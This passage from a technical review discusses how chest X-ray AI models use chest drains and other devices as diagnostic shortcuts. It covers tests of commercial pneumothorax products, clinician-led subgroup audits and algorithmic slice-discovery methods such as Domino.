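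Low resolution is at most part of the explanation. Weng and colleagues also used 224-pixel images, and their pneumothorax network still had an AUROC of about 0.7 when drains gave no information about the label. Some evidence of the air probably remained visible, such as the missing lung markings beyond the pleural line. Higher resolution helps only a little on average. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average AUROC across the findings in ChestX-ray14 rose from 0.827 at 256 pixels to 0.842 at 1,024. Jabbour and colleagues used 512-pixel images, and their networks still used age and sex as shortcuts.

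*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), a study outside medicine, independently varied how easily a network can extract a feature and how well that feature predicts the label. It found that networks can rely on an easily extracted feature even when another predicts the label better. A network trained on chest X-rays may therefore rely on an obvious pacemaker over a fainter but more informative sign.

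A cue can do harm without being easier to learn than the real signs, contrary to the argument in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a test on bird photographs with two misleading cues. The network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly, at least early in training. The slower cue influenced the final predictions more, probably because it agreed with the label more often (0.95 against 0.78). A faint plastic tube could therefore mislead a model if it almost always accompanies the disease.

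Developers can sometimes cover the cue. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study by Paul Yi and collaborators of 40,561 arm and shoulder X-rays, in which networks focused on the printed side and staff labels in 89% of 500 heat maps. Covering the labels shifted the networks' focus to the bones and slightly raised the AUROC, from 0.844 to 0.857. Breathing tubes and ECG leads are harder to cover because they cross the part of the chest the model needs to examine.

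### When a device is a fair hint

Radiologists also use devices as hints. They may look harder for signs of heart failure when they see a pacemaker, and they will check for a pneumothorax when they see a newly placed central line, because inserting the line can puncture the lung. This is reasonable because the device only affects where they look, and they still need to see air to report a pneumothorax. A classifier combines the device and the air into a single score, so a strong enough device cue can produce a high score even when no air is visible.

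Whether a cue helps depends largely on how common it is among patients whose disease hasn't been diagnosed yet. A new central line is present before anyone diagnoses the pneumothorax it caused, so giving it weight can help a model find undiagnosed cases. A drain put in to treat a pneumothorax appears only after diagnosis, so relying on it makes a model worse at finding them. Pacemakers can have either effect. For someone who has had one for years, a pacemaker is a fair hint of undiagnosed heart failure. But patients with no history of heart disease are unlikely to have one, so a model that relies on pacemakers will score them too low.

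The association also has to hold wherever the model is used. Jabbour and colleagues note that older people are at greater risk of pneumonia, so recognising age may help a model if that remains true in other hospitals. Links between devices and diseases, such as the link between drains and pneumothorax, are often less stable.

Whether a model should use a pacemaker as evidence also depends on the question. A pacemaker is relevant to why a patient is breathless, but whether the heart is enlarged should be judged from its size. Irmici and colleagues give the usual definition of an enlarged heart as one more than half as wide as the chest, and a pacemaker doesn't change that measurement. They also note that bedridden heart patients often have their X-rays taken from the front, which makes the heart look larger than it is. A model that has learned to associate pacemakers with large hearts could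 add to this error.

Even a valid cue can mislead a doctor who counts it twice. Suppose 20% of breathless patients have heart failure, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a pacemaker multiplies the odds by 3 and the signs in the lungs multiply them by 4, independently of each other, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A doctor who already knows about the pacemaker starts at odds of 3 to 4. If the model's result combines both pieces of evidence, it multiplies those odds by 12, and the doctor reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. With a score based only on the lungs, the doctor would have reached the correct 75%.

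Models also need to recognise devices so that their position can be checked, because a misplaced tube can kill. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* cites 21 deaths and 79 cases of harm from misplaced stomach tubes in England and Wales between 2005 and 2010. In British health service reports, more than half of the serious incidents with misplaced devices involved someone misreading the X-ray taken to check the position. If a network both checks tubes and diagnoses disease, developers can't remove everything it has learned about devices. Pahde and colleagues point out that the same internal feature can be misleading for one label and valid for another, so developers have to limit its influence on each output separately.

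## Commercial products tested with and without drains

Most of the models that failed on undrained pneumothoraces were research networks trained on public archives. Companies can pay for better labels, and the main evidence that a model can avoid this failure comes from a commercial product, Annalise CXR. The Australian company Annalise.ai trained it to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*

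The test set had 2,557 X-ray examinations, a little over half from a private Australian radiology company and the rest from MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists labelled each one, with access to the patient's clinical reports, earlier and later imaging, and any chest CT reports. They counted a pneumothorax as "tension" if it had pushed the centre of the chest towards the other lung, and as "simple" if it had not.

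| Examinations | Simple cases | AUROC | Tension cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

### The margin of 0.05

Seah and colleagues treated a fall in AUROC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. For each subgroup, they calculated the difference from the overall AUROC, with a confidence interval widened to allow for eight comparisons. The product passed in a subgroup if the lower end of the interval was above −0.05, and it passed in all eight.

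This margin is wide for such an accurate product. An AUROC of 0.981 means the model ranks 1.9% of pairs wrongly, and a fall of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%. But for the undrained cases (simple pneumothorax), the interval ran from −0.002 to 0.011, so the product would also have passed with a margin of 0.01.

The main limitation of having only 65 undrained cases is that they are too few to divide further by size. This matters because the foundation models tested by Li and colleagues often missed small undrained pneumothoraces. The 39 undrained tension cases add little reassurance, since a pneumothorax that displaces the centre of the chest is hard to overlook.

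Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the test films came from the same population as the training films, although no patient was in both sets. Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the original audit, was one of the other two. Oakden-Rayner's involvement gives some assurance that the team chose relevant subgroups, but it doesn't replace a test on another hospital's films.

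### Why broad labelling might help

Seah and colleagues attribute the result to the 124 labels. A network trained with a separate label for drains has to learn that they are a different finding from pneumothorax. Otherwise, it can treat a drain as part of what "pneumothorax" means. As circumstantial evidence, they note that AUROC fell most among patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup of the four without a related training label. They acknowledge that a pneumothorax is harder to see in these patients, which could also explain the fall.

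This explanation is incomplete because a drain label trains a network to detect drains but does not prevent the pneumothorax output from using the same internal features. The coding agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and adjusted the features so that they no longer revealed the drain.

Better pneumothorax labels may have helped as much as the extra drain labels. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax* (Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues, 2022) reports that three radiologists labelled each of the more than 750,000 training films. They probably caught many untreated pneumothoraces that labels taken from reports would miss. Seah and colleagues didn't train the same network without the drain label, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

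*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* tested a later version of the product on the same examinations. The product's AUROC for detecting breathing tubes, stomach tubes and central venous lines was above 0.99. The study didn't include chest drains. The result shows that the network recognises tubes very well. It would need this ability to distinguish tubes from disease, but also to use them as a shortcut.

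The product was less accurate at judging whether a tube was in the right place, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. For central lines inserted through an arm vein, the AUROC was as low as 0.79, about 0.08 below the AUROC for all central lines. That difference is larger than the margin used in the pneumothorax study, so a model trained on many labels can still be less accurate for some subgroups.

### False alarms on films with drains

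Seah and colleagues reported within-group AUROCs, which compare undrained pneumothoraces only with undrained controls. False alarms on controls with a drain can't affect the undrained AUROC, and they barely affect the overall AUROC. Of the 280 examinations with a drain, 101 showed a simple pneumothorax and the other 179 were controls. Pairs of an undrained case and a drained control make up only 3% of all pairs. The published counts and AUROCs are therefore compatible with a misaligned AUROC, calculated from those pairs alone, anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.

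Hillis and colleagues provide the missing information for a related product, Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax. They tested it on 985 films from four US hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group.

| Films | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 144 | 47 | 0.931 | 98.6% | 46.8% |
| Without a drain | 291 | 503 | 0.982 | 92.1% | 96.2% |

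The product flagged 25 of the 47 controls with a drain, but only 19 of the 503 without one. Controls with drains made up 9% of all controls but accounted for more than half of the false alarms. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists chest drains, skin folds and rib edges among the common causes of false alarms in earlier studies.

Hillis and colleagues suggest that the model may use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, or that it may respond to a pneumothorax that has resolved. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been real pneumothoraces. The team selected 500 films because the original report mentioned a pneumothorax, but the study's radiologists, who saw only the X-ray, confirmed fewer than 450. Some controls may therefore have had a pneumothorax that the first radiologist knew about from a CT scan or the patient's history.

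The product doesn't seem to react to medical hardware in general. Its specificity was 88.5% on films with devices other than drains, such as pacemakers, breathing tubes and central lines, and 93.6% on films without them. It was only 41.7% on films with air under the skin. That air often accompanies a pneumothorax, and some of the same patients probably had drains, so these figures can't isolate the drain's effect.

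The product still does much better than CheXNet did in Munich. Putting the published counts and AUROCs into the four-part sum gives a misaligned AUROC of at least 0.84, compared with 0.48 to 0.59 for CheXNet. The product therefore usually scores an untreated pneumothorax higher than an image with a drain but no pneumothorax, even though it flags about half of the controls with drains.

The overall sensitivity on undrained films, 92.1%, is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the team searched specifically for tension cases. The product found all 128 of these, 107 of which had no drain. Among the remaining pneumothoraces, it found 121 of 123 with a drain (98%) and 161 of 184 without one (88%).

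Size may explain much of this gap. The product found 98.9% of pneumothoraces at least 2 cm wide and 86.6% of smaller ones. The published totals imply that at least 20 of the 25 it missed were both small and undrained. But size can't explain the false alarms on drained controls.

The test was only partly independent. Annalise.ai funded it, and three of the authors, including Seah, worked for the company or were seconded to it.

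### Tests by hospital teams

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo Hospital tested a different company's product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID, on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. They compared its result for each side of the chest with a CT scan taken within six hours of the X-ray. The product found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%).

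This result is more convincing because a detection counted only if CXR-AID's heat map of suspicious areas highlighted a place where the CT scan showed air. Highlighting a drain somewhere else didn't count. But there were so few cases that the true sensitivities could differ by 15 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of the pneumothorax. Treated patients may have had less air, which is harder to detect, and the drain could have made up for that.

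Nakamura and colleagues also excluded 22 pneumothoraces because doctors had inserted a drain between the CT scan and the X-ray. The exclusion was reasonable, since the drain would have changed the amount of air, but it removed patients whose doctors had just decided to treat them. Early detection could matter a great deal for these patients.

The size of the pneumothorax affected sensitivity far more than the presence of a drain. Sensitivity was 97.4% for air pockets more than 35 mm deep on the CT scan and 44.9% for smaller ones. Earlier research on injured patients suggests that doctors can safely observe pneumothoraces up to 35 mm without inserting a drain, so many of the missed cases may not have needed one. Nakamura and colleagues still advise caution with patients on ventilators, in whom a small pneumothorax can grow.

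The product raised false alarms on 19 of 340 sides without a pneumothorax. Skin folds caused ten of them, and the team attributed none to a chest drain. The absence of false alarms attributed to drains is reassuring only if a fair number of the 340 sides had drains.

In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four products on 2,040 consecutive adult patients at Danish hospitals. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the products came from Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers. Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90% across the products, and from 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and small collections of fluid. The researchers also grouped the results by the number of findings on the film and by the direction of the X-ray beam, but none of these groupings separates treated from untreated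 patients.

In December 2025, Katrina Nash of Oxford University Hospitals and colleagues were due to present a test of nine products on 394 films. Carey reports sensitivities from 54.3% to 92.5% in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*. With differences this large, a good result for one company's product is weak evidence of how well another's performs.

Some products also miss many cases when pneumothorax is rare in the test set. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (2023), 2% of patients had a pneumothorax, and the sensitivity of Siemens' AI-Rad Companion ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the threshold. The sensitivities changed in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests that the test set had only about ten pneumothorax cases. At the most sensitive threshold, 77% of the flags were false positives.

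The patient's position can also matter. Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets* describes a product that matched human readers overall but did worse on bedside films. Patients X-rayed in bed are often sicker and may be more likely to have a drain, so a test that compares films with and without drains but doesn't account for position could underestimate how much the drain helps detection.

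### Evidence from routine use

A product can be accurate on stored films without speeding up treatment. A Cleveland hospital examined this with GE's Critical Care Suite, which runs on portable X-ray machines. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* reports a sensitivity of 60.4% and a specificity of 96.6% on 12,728 films, and faster reporting by radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting* gives an AUROC of 0.78 overall and 0.93 for moderate and large pneumothoraces.

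The researchers used the radiologists' final reports as the reference standard, and these reports can mention a pneumothorax already under treatment as well as a new one. Intensive-care patients with drains often have repeated X-rays, so some of the time saved may have been on films of patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis.

X-rays taken after a lung biopsy are more relevant to untreated patients, because the needle can puncture the lung and any pneumothorax is usually new. AuntMinnie's *AI detects pneumothorax after lung needle biopsies* describes a comparison of two groups of 676 films. Radiologists found 67.1% of pneumothoraces without the software and 85.4% with it. The groups had different films, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the improvement. Doctors also know to look for a pneumothorax after a biopsy, so the gain might differ when nobody suspects one.

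A randomised trial in Taiwan should provide stronger evidence, but it has no results yet. In *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System*, Tsai, Chu and colleagues (2025) planned to assign 18 intensive-care units at three hospitals to either a detection system or normal care. The system checks X-rays for pneumothorax and for misplaced breathing and stomach tubes. Data collection is scheduled to run from January 2026 to December 2027.

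The main outcome is death in hospital from any cause, which covers treated and untreated patients, most of whom won't have a pneumothorax. Even if deaths fell, the trial couldn't show whether detecting pneumothorax or detecting misplaced tubes was responsible. The time until doctors insert a chest drain, a secondary outcome, is more informative because it concerns patients whose pneumothorax hasn't yet been drained. The team doesn't plan to collect the images, so it won't be able to sort them later by whether they show a drain.

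The trial may also be too small for its main outcome. Tsai and colleagues hope to reduce deaths from 28% to 25% and calculate that 10,900 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting this. But patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, and the team assumes that 1% of the variation in deaths is between units. With only 18 units, 10,900 patients would provide about as much information as 1,500 randomised individually, and the chance of detecting the reduction would be less than 40%. The protocol allows the team to change the main outcome after a pilot study, for instance to the time it takes to detect a misplaced tube.

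### Which settings the good results cover

The evidence for Annalise.ai's products is strongest where hardly anyone has a drain, as in an outpatient clinic or among new arrivals in an emergency department. The relevant AUROCs there are 0.986 and 0.982, measured on films without drains. The Tokyo study gives weaker support for CXR-AID in emergency and intensive care, mainly for large pneumothoraces. The comparisons of other products don't show whether those products work equally well in patients without a drain.

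A hospital queue that includes surgical wards would also contain films of patients who already have drains. If the American version of Annalise.ai's product processed the imaginary test set of 1,100 films with the sensitivities and specificities that Hillis and colleagues measured, it would flag about 160 films: 79 with a pneumothorax and a drain, 27 with a drain but no pneumothorax, 36 with neither, and 18 with an untreated pneumothorax. The product would find 18 of the 20 untreated cases, but two-thirds of its flags would be on patients who already had a drain.

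The full version of the product also detects drains, so a hospital could put flagged films with a drain in a separate, less urgent queue. This broad labelling could help even if drains affect the pneumothorax score. The main queue would then hold 54 flagged films, one in three of which would show an untreated pneumothorax. The drain detector would have to be reliable, because a film wrongly marked as showing a drain could leave an untreated patient waiting in the less urgent queue.

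## Audits with subgroups chosen by clinicians

Researchers could test Annalise.ai's products on films without a chest drain because they already knew that drains mattered. With a new product or another disease, someone first has to work out which subgroups to check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two ways for clinicians to do this, schema completion and error audit.

### Starting from a list or from the errors

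A schema is the set of labels used to describe a dataset. In **schema completion**, a specialist adds labels to the schema before seeing any of the model's results. The new labels cover kinds of case that differ in appearance or in what they mean for the patient. The specialist applies them to every test film, and the developer then scores the model on each kind of case. The training films can keep their original labels, which saves a lot of work.

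Clinicians list the subgroups before the audit, so a professional body can agree on the list and have every developer report the same subgroups. The main weakness is that the list omits any subgroup the clinicians didn't think of. Labelling every subgroup on the list can also take more time than the auditors have.

In an **error audit**, like the one that exposed the chest-drain gap in ChestX-ray14, a specialist compares the model's misses and false alarms with cases it got right. The specialist then labels the test set for any feature that seems unusually common among the errors, so that the developer can score the model separately on cases with and without that feature.

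An error audit needs fewer labels and can reveal unexpected failures, but it can easily miss a rare subgroup. It can also exaggerate a problem, because the auditor picks a feature because it is common among the errors and then measures its effect on the same films. Measuring the effect on new films would give a less biased estimate.

### Hip fractures and metal implants

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied schema completion to a model that detects hip fractures, built with X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. A radiologist labelled the fractures by their position on the thigh bone and by how far the broken parts had moved apart.

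| Kind of fracture | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Just below the head of the bone (subcapital) | 169 | 0.987 |
| Through the neck of the bone (cervical) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Through the bony bumps below the neck (pertrochanteric) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Below the bumps (subtrochanteric) | 29 | 0.957 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 1.000 |
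| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| In several pieces (comminuted) | 169 | 1.000 |

Sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle fractures and for cervical fractures than overall. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures but seem to account for about seven of the roughly twelve misses. The subgroup AUROCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUROC, so a developer who compared only AUROCs could easily have overlooked the problem.

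The team suggests that both subtlety and rarity lowered performance. The evidence for rarity is weaker, since subtrochanteric fractures were rarer than cervical ones and the model found a higher proportion of them, though 29 cases are too few to be sure. The figures for the smaller groups are imprecise. If the model found 34 of the 38 subtle fractures, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 76% to 96%. Some of the published sensitivities don't match any whole number of cases, so the team may have calculated them on a slightly different set of films.

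The team used a partial schema for MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. A network's overall AUROC on 714 test cases was 0.91, but it was 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The network did best on implants although they were the rarest of the three subgroups the radiologist had labelled, probably because metal is so easy to see on an X-ray that a network needs few examples to learn it. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon add that films with implants look less like normal films than those with fractures or degenerative disease do.

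Like a chest drain, an implant shows that someone has already treated the patient. But in MURA an implant counts as an abnormality, so the network is right to respond to it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that the poor result for degenerative disease matters much, because the disease is rarely significant or unexpected. Choosing subgroups therefore requires a clinician's judgement about which failures would harm patients, as well as the ability to notice what looks different.

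### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, built both methods into a longer procedure, which they adapted from one that Raji and colleagues had designed for AI systems in general. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the system is for, how it should improve care and which mistakes must never happen.
2. Mapping: they trace how patients and data pass through the system and list what could go wrong, with the likely consequences. They rank these risks by how severe and how frequent each error would be, and by how likely staff are to catch it in time.
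3. Artifact collection: they gather records such as descriptions of the data and earlier test results, along with the test films and, if possible, access to the model.
4. Testing: they examine individual errors, score the model on subgroups, and try altered or deliberately difficult inputs.
5. Reflection: they decide what to do about the problems. Developers can retrain the model, move its threshold or change its instructions. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the system for some patients or withdraw it.

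Some of the subgroups tested in the fourth stage are defined by patient characteristics that most studies already record, such as age and sex. A specialist lists others in advance for the specific task, and auditors find the rest by examining the model's errors. Liu and colleagues use the chest drain as an example of a task-specific feature. Such features usually need extra labelling, and the risk ranking helps auditors decide which labels are worth collecting. The ranking does not measure safety, and the team warns against setting a score below which a risk counts as acceptable.

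A hospital can do most of this kind of audit without seeing inside the model, as long as it can submit its own cases and get the outputs back. Access to the training films is a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on them and still fail on other films. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to audit systems together, but auditors may be harder to find because few clinicians have the necessary training.

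### An audit of the hip-fracture model

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to the hip-fracture model in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. On 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, the model had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and gave one false positive. The team still found several problems.

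When the team tested the hip fracture model on 81 hips from Stanford, the AUROC was still 0.980. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so a hospital using that threshold would have missed a quarter of the fractures. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%.

A radiologist then reviewed the errors on the 400 Adelaide hips and noticed that many involved abnormal bones. Relabelling identified six hips with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a badly deformed head of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all the hips. With so few cases, the true error rate could be from 12% to 88%, and the radiologist had defined the group after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present such findings as possible problems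 to investigate. If more cases confirmed the problem, the developers could tell hospitals not to use the model on deformed hips.

The model also missed a fracture whose parts had clearly moved apart, which a radiologist would be unlikely to overlook. The broken parts happened to form a smooth curve like the one radiologists look for in an intact hip. This may have misled the model, but a single error is weak evidence for that explanation.

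The subgroups listed in advance did not reveal the problem with abnormal bones. The model had a higher AUROC than the radiologists in every one except subtle fractures (0.964 against 0.982), of which the test set had only nine.

The hip-fracture team excluded hips with metal implants from the start because it considered a fracture after surgery a different kind of injury. This kept many treated patients out of the training and test sets. Developers of pneumothorax models could likewise exclude films with chest drains, but they would also need a reliable way to recognise those films when the model is in use. The hip-fracture system recognises implants automatically.

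### A schema for pneumothorax

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has already published much of a schema for pneumothorax. Its specification for pneumothorax software covers drains, size, position, tension and skin folds, and recommends placing possible pneumothoraces without a drain before those with one in the reading queue. ACR's *Use Cases as Corner Stones* describes such specifications as guidance for developers. A version of the pneumothorax specification existed by June 2019, when Imaging Technology News (2019) reported that the labels for the SIIM-ACR competition followed it.

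The schema below adds air under the skin, which isn't in the specification. The label "pneumothorax" should mean that air is visible around the lung, with the drain recorded separately. Otherwise, a film with a drain and a fully expanded lung could count as a positive.

| Feature | Labels | Films to label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | none, present, recently removed | all | Separates patients under treatment from those who may be undiagnosed |
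| Size | under 1 cm, 1 to 2 cm, over 2 cm | positives | Small pneumothoraces are harder to see, which can look like an effect of the drain |
| Position | upright, supine | all | In supine patients, the air rises to the front and may show no clear edge |
| Tension | yes, no | positives | A miss is most dangerous here |
| Air under the skin | yes, no | all | It often accompanies a pneumothorax, so a model can use it as a shortcut |
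| Look-alikes | skin fold, air-filled blister, other, none | negatives | ACR calls skin folds the most common cause of false positives |

The negatives need drain labels too, because the team can't calculate the misaligned AUROC without them. The people assigning the labels shouldn't see the model's scores, which could influence how they label doubtful films.

### How many undrained cases a test needs

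Suppose a model's overall sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity on undrained pneumothoraces is only 80%. If a test measures a sensitivity of *p* on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a measured sensitivity of 80%, this gives the following intervals.

| Undrained cases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 62% to 98% |
| 62 | 70% to 90% |
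| 120 | 73% to 87% |
| 250 | 75% to 85% |

With 20 undrained cases, a measured fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% could be due to chance. With 62, the confidence interval around a measured 80% only just reaches 90%. But if the true sensitivity is 80%, the measured value will be higher than that about half the time, and the interval will then include 90%. The team needs about 120 undrained cases for roughly an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The imaginary test set of 1,100 films has 20, so a team collecting films at random would need about 6,600. The comparison by Graf and colleagues had 39 undrained cases, which is too few, while the American test of Annalise.ai's product had 291.

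The formula is least accurate for small samples and for sensitivities near 100%. For the hip-fracture model, which had a sensitivity of 95.5% on 200 fractures, it gives an interval of 92.6% to 98.4%, while Oakden-Rayner reports 91.8% to 97.9%.

Subgroups shrink quickly when a team combines features. If 40% of the 120 undrained pneumothoraces are under 1 cm wide, 48 remain. If half of those patients were supine, 24 remain. If one in ten of those 24 had air under the skin, only two or three remain. The five features that apply to positives, with drains simplified to present or absent, allow 48 combinations, 24 of them without a drain. Finding 120 cases for each of those 24 would take 2,880 undrained pneumothoraces, and some combinations, such as a tension pneumothorax under 1 cm wide, hardly ever occur.

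Testing many subgroups also produces false positives. Even if the model performed equally well in all 24 subgroups, about one would appear to differ by chance at the usual 95% confidence level. Liu and colleagues therefore advise confirming a suspicious result on a larger sample.

A more realistic plan is to score each feature separately, along with a few combinations chosen in advance, such as small undrained pneumothoraces in supine patients. The team can then search the archive for those cases instead of collecting thousands more films at random. ACR's *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Chest Radiograph* similarly recommends that software for detecting small spots on the lung be tested with extra cases under 1 cm and in places where readers tend to miss them. Adding hard or easy cases changes the overall score, as the extra tension cases probably did in the American test of Annalise.ai's product,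 so the team should report each subgroup separately.

### Can the list ever be complete?

One objection to schema completion is that there are always more subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give the example of a skin-cancer dataset whose more than 2,000 diagnostic categories did not cover marks on the skin, which have caused similar models to fail.

They reply that a test needs to cover only subgroups that are both likely to cause errors and dangerous to get wrong. Errors are likely in subgroups that are rare, badly labelled or hard to see. A professional body could list the subgroups for each task once and update the list occasionally. For pneumothorax, these criteria exclude fewer subgroups than they would for many diseases, because they count every untreated case as high-risk.

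The reply also assumes that specialists can predict where a model will fail. They could have predicted the failure with chest drains, which Taylor and colleagues allowed for when they built their own model in 2018. But the specialist's list for the hip-fracture model omitted abnormal bones. Even an incomplete list can be useful, since a single entry for drains would have revealed the gap in ChestX-ray14.

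Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon also propose continuing the audit after a product's release. If errors cluster in a subgroup that isn't on the list, the auditors add it, and later developers have to test for it. An ACR practice parameter on how radiology departments should adopt AI covers testing a product locally before use and monitoring it afterwards.

Monitoring is better at catching false alarms than misses. A radiologist who opens a flagged film can often see that nothing is wrong. If the model and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, the error may go unnoticed unless the patient gets worse or has another scan. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals don't routinely establish the true diagnosis in every case, so auditors may have to rely on incident reports and feedback from users. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that some subgroups may not be distinguishable on an X-ray. An auditor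 who looks only at the images can't find those subgroups.

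## Algorithms that search for failing subgroups

In **slice discovery**, an algorithm rather than a clinician chooses the subgroups, or "slices". It groups similar films and picks out the groups on which the model performs badly. A person then works out what the films in each of these groups have in common.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps:

1. Turn each film into a list of numbers that describes its content. Most methods take this list from the last stage of the model under test, just before it calculates a score.
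2. Shorten the lists, if necessary, to make grouping easier.
3. Group films with similar lists.
4. Rank the groups by how badly the model does on them.

### The k-means test of 2020

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple search on models whose weak subgroups they already knew. They used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, assigning each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. For each label, they sorted the test images into two clusters, then three, four and five. Each time, they considered only clusters containing more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

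| Images | Subgroup | Share in high-error cluster | Share in low-error cluster | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, carnivores | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, outdoor scenes | Forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, household objects | Lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| MURA, abnormal | Metal implants | 29% | 26% | 11% |
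| MURA, abnormal | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The high-error cluster from ChestX-ray14 contained mostly patients without a drain. On MURA, the two clusters hardly differed, although the model did much better on implants than on joint disease. If the MURA percentages all describe the same films, most films with joint disease must have been in other clusters, which the selection rule discarded.

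The test shows that k-means can separate a subgroup the researchers already knew about, but not that someone who had never thought of drains would have looked at the cluster and recognised what its images had in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether such clusters are useful in practice.

### GEORGE and Domino

GEORGE, also from 2020, both finds hidden subgroups and trains a model to perform better on them. It relies on the observation that unlabelled subclasses often form separate clusters in a network's internal features. GEORGE reduces each image's features to one or two numbers and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. It then uses these clusters as group labels in training that focuses on the worst-performing group. This improved accuracy on the worst hidden subclass without any subgroup labels, but on SIIM-ACR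 it reduced reliance on chest drains much less than outlining the air did.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took the features from a separate CLIP-type network trained on images and text. Their Gaussian mixture also takes the model's errors into account. For each film, it calculates how well the film fits each group:

fit = P(group) × P(features | group) × [P(label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

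The number γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a film's features are four times as likely in group A as in group B. The film shows a pneumothorax that the model missed, and this combination of label and prediction is three times as likely in B as in A. With γ = 1, the film fits A better, by 4 to 3. Setting γ to 2 squares the 3, so the film then fits B better, by 9 to 4. Raising γ therefore groups errors together more effectively, but the films in a group may look less alike.

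Domino can also suggest a name for each group. It averages the features of the group's images, subtracts the average for the whole class, and finds the phrase that best matches what is left.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak subgroup, using photographs, chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, the first name it suggested for a subgroup was correct or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of subgroup. They warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, a fair concern given that it missed nearly two-thirds of the subgroups.

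Domino's refinements helped least with subgroups like undrained pneumothorax, where a model fails because a misleading cue it relies on is absent. For these subgroups, the tested model's own features worked about as well on X-rays as features from the image-and-text networks, presumably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. On photographs, sorting the images into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives worked better than Domino's mixture model. The radiologist in the original audit used a similar approach.

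### Drains and the gap between men and women

Several studies had found that chest X-ray models were more accurate for one sex than the other on some diseases, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. One of them had ruled out breast shadows as the reason. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to look for another explanation.

They trained pneumothorax models on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using one film per patient and equal numbers of men and women. To shorten the feature lists, they added a small layer to the network and trained that layer on the same diagnostic task, so that it would tend to keep whatever affected the score. They then clustered the films with a pneumothorax separately from those without one.

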